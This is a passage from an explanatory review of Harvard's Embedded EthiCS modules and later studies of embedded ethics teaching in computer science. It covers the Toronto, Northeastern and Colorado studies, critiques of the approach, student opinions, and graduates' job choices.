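About a quarter of the students added comments. Most were positive, and many of these students wanted more ethics and more practice in ethical reasoning. Some wanted more breadth or depth, and others more background. One complained that modules in two courses overlapped, which the authors took as a reason to coordinate them.

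The survey can show whether students enjoyed a module and thought it useful, but not whether they learned to reason better. It had no baseline, comparison group or test of reasoning. Students who skipped the class or ignored the survey may have had a lower opinion of the module.

Each module is small by design, so the authors did not expect surveys before and after a single course to detect a meaningful effect. They wanted instead to follow students for years, through their degrees and into their careers.

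This makes sense for habituation, which the authors expect only from repeated modules, but it is less convincing for the three skills. If a module teaches students why two tests of fairness conflict, for example, a short exercise before and after the class could show whether they learned it. The students' assignments might also have provided some evidence, but the authors report no results from them.

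## How did computing educators receive the paper, and what did their tests find?

Computing educators mostly welcomed the Harvard paper, and within a few years several universities were running similar programs. In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) credits Embedded EthiCS with popularising its way of teaching ethics. Kopec and colleagues list programs at Stanford, MIT and Toronto, and Stanford's uses the Harvard name. They also warn that the popularity of embedded ethics has grown much faster than the evidence that it works.

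It is hard to tell how much of this growth the paper caused. Northeastern began its modules with Mozilla Foundation money in 2019, the year the journal article appeared, and Toronto followed in 2020. Dougherty traces the wider movement to notorious failures of algorithms in the mid-2010s and to calls within computing for more professional responsibility, so other universities had reasons besides the paper to act.

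Toronto's program is now much larger than Harvard's. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports more than 10,000 enrolments a year on its *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* page, more than Harvard counted in its first six years. In May 2024, Toronto's organisers ran a webinar on building such a program, and academics from 64 institutions took part.

Many departments still do not require students to study ethics. According to Dougherty, one recent review found that 33% of 250 computer science programs required a stand-alone ethics course. Another study, which also counted embedded teaching, found that 55% of 100 American programs required some ethics.

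### Toronto's three studies

Diane Horton and five colleagues at Toronto tested two modules in winter 2021, in a second programming course for computer science majors. The details here come from *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses: Does it Work?'*, a reader's online summary of their paper. The modules were about contact tracing for COVID-19, where privacy can conflict with public health. Students argued for the view of an assigned stakeholder, such as a health professional, and completed a short writing assignment worth 1% of their grade.

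The comparison group was students in a different second programming course, which had no modules. Both groups answered six questions, before and after, about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them (self-efficacy). The maximum score was 42.

| Group | Students | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 |
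| No modules | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 |

The students with modules gained a little over four points, or about 0.7 of a point per question, while the other students' scores barely changed. The two groups had almost the same scores at the start, but Horton's team did not assign students to them at random. The comparison group had more women (38% against 24%) and more students who were the first in their families to go to university or college (15% against 6%). Differences between the courses might explain part of the gap, but the modules probably explain some of it too, because the gap is so large after one term.

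The Harvard authors expected repeated modules to have a "compounding effect". Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, examined students who had modules in more than one course. According to the summary in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), students again gained confidence from a first module, but having several modules in one semester did not raise it further. Scores fell between semesters, and modules in later semesters brought them back to their earlier level.

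If the effect compounded, later modules should have pushed scores above that level. Toronto's results suggest that later modules restore the effect rather than add to it. Horton and colleagues conclude that "more is not necessarily better" and that a modest number of modules, spaced over a degree, may be enough to keep students interested and confident. This is useful advice for a department with little money. Toronto's target was at least one module a year for a typical computer science student by 2025.

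The Harvard authors could reply that they hoped for habituation, which a questionnaire about confidence doesn't measure. A student might be no more confident after a fifth module than after a first, yet quicker to notice a problem in the middle of a design task. The Toronto results give no reason to believe this, but they do support part of the case for repetition, because the drop between semesters suggests that the effect of a single module fades.

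Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied students on work placements in *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* They asked whether modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own and helped them recognise and deal with ethical issues at work. Their results suggest that modules can have these effects, though the researchers call for further assessment. Horton was more definite in a University of Toronto article, saying that her team had evidence that students became better at spotting ethical issues at work and that the modules helped them deal with those issues.

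The Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes students on what they did in their internships. One added accessibility features that nobody had asked for, "out of my own pocket". Another, a data engineer, realised that some personal data might not have been collected ethically and handled it more carefully. These accounts are relevant because the program hopes to change conduct, but the institute chose them for a page promoting the program, and the students may already have been inclined to act this way.

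### Northeastern's study

In fall 2021, Kopec and colleagues tested Northeastern's modules in seven sections of five courses. They preregistered the study, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Of 416 students, 189 gave usable answers both before and after their module. The study had no comparison group.

The modules aimed to change four attitudes, including the belief that whatever is legal is also morally acceptable. Students rated their agreement with a statement about each attitude on a five-point scale. The survey also had a control statement about how sure students had been of their choice of major before they enrolled. A module could not change that, so the researchers expected its ratings to stay the same.

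| Statement, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All technology design involves values at several points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Control: before enrolling, I was confident about my major | 3.63 | 3.71 |

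The first three attitudes moved significantly in the direction the researchers wanted, but the control also rose, by 0.08. Agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice rose by exactly the same amount, so that gain may only reflect students' greater readiness to agree the second time. When Kopec and colleagues allowed for the control, only the results about values in design and about the law remained significant. The result about the law is more convincing in one respect, because students came to *disagree* with the statement more, and a general drift towards agreement would have made them disagree less.

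Many students had little room to improve. Before the module, 64% already strongly agreed that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice.

After the module, students also tended to agree that it had made them better at noticing ethical implications (an average of 4.13 out of 5) and had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03). To check whether students were just being polite, the researchers asked if the module had improved their programming, and the average was only 2.58. This shows that students weren't agreeing with everything, but they could still have overrated the module's effect on their ethics out of politeness.

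### How much help does a module need?

Kopec and colleagues used these results to dispute two pieces of Harvard's advice. The Harvard authors say it is crucial that professors participate fully in designing modules and are personally involved in the class. At Northeastern, the philosophers built some modules with minimal consultation, partly because of the pandemic, and not every professor took an active part in class. The Harvard authors also say that a program needs funding for teaching assistants and postdocs, including senior ones. Northeastern has no doctoral program in philosophy, and its two permanent teachers spent only part of their time on the program.

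The study shows that a program can shift some attitudes without Harvard's arrangements. It doesn't show whether those arrangements would add anything, because Kopec and colleagues did not compare modules that had close faculty involvement with modules that lacked it. They agree that involvement is beneficial, and some of their modules were revisions of earlier ones that computer scientists had helped to create. Their stronger point is that some professors have such heavy teaching loads that even a modest demand on their time could deter them. *Embedded EthiCS* reports that professors in the Harvard pilot called the burden modest, but they may have had more time to spare.

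Kopec now directs Harvard's program. In *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, an October 2023 column for the Harvard Crimson, Wang quoted him as saying that professors there "just have limited time" to help. Kopec also said that one permanent post in each department for teaching interdisciplinary courses in computing ethics would solve many problems. That is close to the staffing he had known at Northeastern.

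Other educators have looked for approaches that need even fewer resources. Fiesler, Friske and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes*, call Embedded EthiCS resource-intensive but effective. They cite only the Harvard paper for its effectiveness, and that paper's evidence was a survey of student opinion. At the University of Colorado Boulder, they rewrote two ordinary programming assignments to raise ethical questions while teaching the same technical skills.

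In one assignment, students learned about conditional statements by writing a program that chooses advertisements. The program first advertised dog food to dog owners. Next, it predicted from a user's number of friends whether the user was an extrovert, and put a dog or a cat in the advertisement accordingly. Finally, it chose cheap or expensive products based on the user's age and postcode. In the other assignment, students wrote an algorithm to recommend college applicants, then looked for people it would treat badly, such as an applicant who scored zero for "demonstrated interest" because they had no computer at home.

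Fiesler and colleagues report figures from a course of about 700 students, 135 of whom answered the survey. A third of respondents said they had learned more from the admissions assignment than from their other assignments, and 10% said they had learned less. For the advertising assignment, the figures were 13% and 12%. About half wanted more assignments of this kind. In Harvard's pilot, 85% on average wanted more ethics, but the questions and students were different. The Colorado results suggest that ethics need not get in the way of learning to program, which might reassure a reluctant professor. They are much weaker evidence that anyone's reasoning improved. Some students, asked to describe an ethics concept from the course, wrote about plagiarism.

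The method still needs somebody who knows ethics. Specialists from outside the courses rewrote the assignments, and guest speakers gave short talks afterwards.

Dougherty's proposal for courses on the theory of computation doesn't require a specialist in class. After proving a theorem, the instructor would spend 10 to 15 minutes on a question about its implications. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Students could then ask which products claim to do what the theorem rules out. Dougherty admits that the case for the proposal rests on argument and not data, and adds that nobody seems to have tested whether students apply such reasoning from theory courses in later technical ones.

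Dougherty also counted the modules in Harvard's public repository up to fall 2023 and found none in the theory of computation. The repository may be incomplete, since a Harvard student told Wang about skipping a module while taking "Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science".

### Vague goals, missing politics and missing disciplines

Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, support embedded ethics but think its teachers have not worked out what they are trying to achieve. A module might introduce concepts, encourage reflection on professional duties or build a skill, and each aim calls for a different lesson. Their proposal draws on virtue ethics. They compare ethical habits to skiing, where doing it well once does not make someone an excellent skier. They therefore think students should practise ethics through exercises, as they practise programming, and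 teachers should judge a module more by its activities than by the theories it covers.

This criticism is only partly fair to Harvard. The Harvard authors did state goals, some of which Ferdman and Ratti list, and Harvard's philosophers built their classes around exercises. But the goals lack a standard for telling whether a student has reached them. This may be one reason researchers have measured confidence, which is much easier to measure with a survey.

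Ferdman and Ratti also complain that modules treat political questions as matters of personal morality. They argue that a society decides through its institutions how self-driving cars should behave, and that an engineer's private judgement cannot settle the question. They therefore want teachers to use political philosophy too, including work on legitimate power and disagreement. Some of Harvard's modules already did this. The fake news module covered what Facebook owed to democracy, and the machine learning module used theories of discrimination that concern the standing of whole groups. But Harvard's modules covered political questions only where the topic raised them, and Ferdman and Ratti want every module to have an explicit political part.

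Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can’t Sit With Us*, make a more radical criticism. They analysed more than 100 AI ethics syllabi and argue that the field practises "exclusionary pedagogy", in which computer scientists condense ethics into a form that suits them and shut out the humanities and social sciences. Students then come to see themselves as "ethical unicorns", who can solve social problems as well as technical ones. In companies, engineers are often absent when executives or sales staff make harmful decisions. Raji and colleagues cite the Quebec bridge that collapsed in 1907. A royal commission blamed engineers, including Theodore Cooper, but a review of the organisation attributed the collapse to confused contracts.

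They conclude that "quick ethics fixes", such as modules developed largely for and within computer science, are not enough. Harvard has a good reply to part of this criticism, because philosophers write and teach its modules. But philosophy is only one discipline, and a philosopher may know no more than a programmer about how a company makes decisions or how a product affects poor neighbourhoods. Northeastern's modules explicitly teach that designers need other kinds of expertise. Agreement with that statement was the only target attitude that did not change significantly, although it started so high that it had little room to rise.

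The point about individual responsibility is harder to answer, because even if a module prepares an engineer to raise a concern, a manager may not listen.

### What Harvard students thought

Some of the harshest criticism came from Harvard undergraduates. Lattman reported in April 2023 that few students took Embedded EthiCS seriously. Naomi Bashkansky, a computer science student active in AI safety, said the lecturers underestimated students and the right answer was usually obvious in advance. Alexander Pedersen thought his first module "really good" and the later ones "almost funny-bad". He said the philosophers had noticeable gaps in their technical knowledge, and that his machine learning module had produced a flow chart about some philosophical concept when it could have examined how biased data affects predictions.

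Pedersen's complaint doesn't fit the hiring exercise that Kate Vredenburgh wrote for the pilot well. But other philosophers later rewrote that module, so a module's quality may depend a good deal on who teaches it that year.

Other students disagreed. Amy Zhou said that her modules had made her "think about the world in different ways", and Annabel Lowe liked having material closer to the real world in a department that favours theory. Salil Vadhan said that the module in his algorithms course was closely connected to the technical material. In one homework problem, students modelled ideas of fairness mathematically. Simmons told Lattman that feedback had been "extremely positive". She expected repeated modules to have an effect but said that measuring it would take time, because the evidence would come from students' work in industry.

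Lattman and Wang each spoke to only a few students, so their articles can't show what most students thought, but they are useful for identifying what goes wrong. Wang found that some assignments were never graded. One student skipped a module's assignment for that reason, and another wrote an essay and never learned what the professor did with it. The Harvard authors had recommended that assignments count towards the course grade, so these problems came from how the courses carried out the program. But grading alone may not be enough. Dougherty cites a review of student attitudes which found that students who see no value in an ethics lesson tend to write whatever satisfies the marking scheme.

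Lattman also raised the deeper problem that a module that improves students' reasoning would do little for someone who already has doubts about a project and goes ahead anyway. As a student, Mark Zuckerberg built Facemash, a site for rating classmates' looks. He launched it even though, as he later admitted, he had thought parts of it "a little sketchy".

### From attitudes to conduct

Citing a review of 100 papers on teaching computing ethics, Abdalla and colleagues note that only a few studies observed students applying their knowledge in real situations. Newer studies have still mostly used questionnaires. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025), for instance, added ethics assignments to three courses and again examined students' self-efficacy and opinions.

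Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) produced a better questionnaire in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. They tested it on two groups of more than 460 computing students and professionals in the United States, and found that scores were associated with whether people said they had noticed or acted on ethical problems at work. People who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism scored higher on some measures of reflection and agency, but they also believed more strongly in techno-solutionism, the idea that technology alone can solve every problem.

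That result is uncomfortable for ethics teachers, but it doesn't show that the courses caused the belief. It also doesn't show whether modules are better, because the survey covered only dedicated courses.

Abdalla and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct by studying job searches. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from universities that taught some AI ethics. Respondents ranked six listed considerations by how much they mattered in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

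The survey then compared each person's stated concerns with the conduct of the companies on their list. Where they conflicted, it described what the company had done and asked for a response. Only 55% of these respondents said they were now less likely to apply. Others said that somebody else would take the job, that every large company does such things, or that lawmakers should deal with it. Many had few other options, and one said they would accept an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

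These results don't show that ethics teaching fails. The study had no comparison group of students who hadn't studied ethics, who might have cared even less, and its sample was a small group of volunteers. It didn't test modules either, since more than half of the universities the researchers checked required a stand-alone course. Still, most of these students had studied ethics, and many could name a concern and then explain it away.

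The respondents also tended to underestimate one another's concerns. While 22% felt strongly about working for a company known to invade privacy, only 1% thought this view was typical in their field. A class discussion could correct that mistake without much effort, and students who know that others share their concerns may find it easier to speak up.

Abdalla and colleagues examined ethics syllabi from the six universities with the most respondents and found only one that explicitly treated students as future workers with choices to make. They recommend that teachers raise realistic dilemmas, such as whom to work for, before students start applying for jobs. The Harvard module that Lattman attended did include a question about what a software engineer should do if they foresee that a design would cause harm, but the question left out the engineer's salary and manager. Lattman answered that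 the engineer should choose a different design, and thought that any decent person would say the same.
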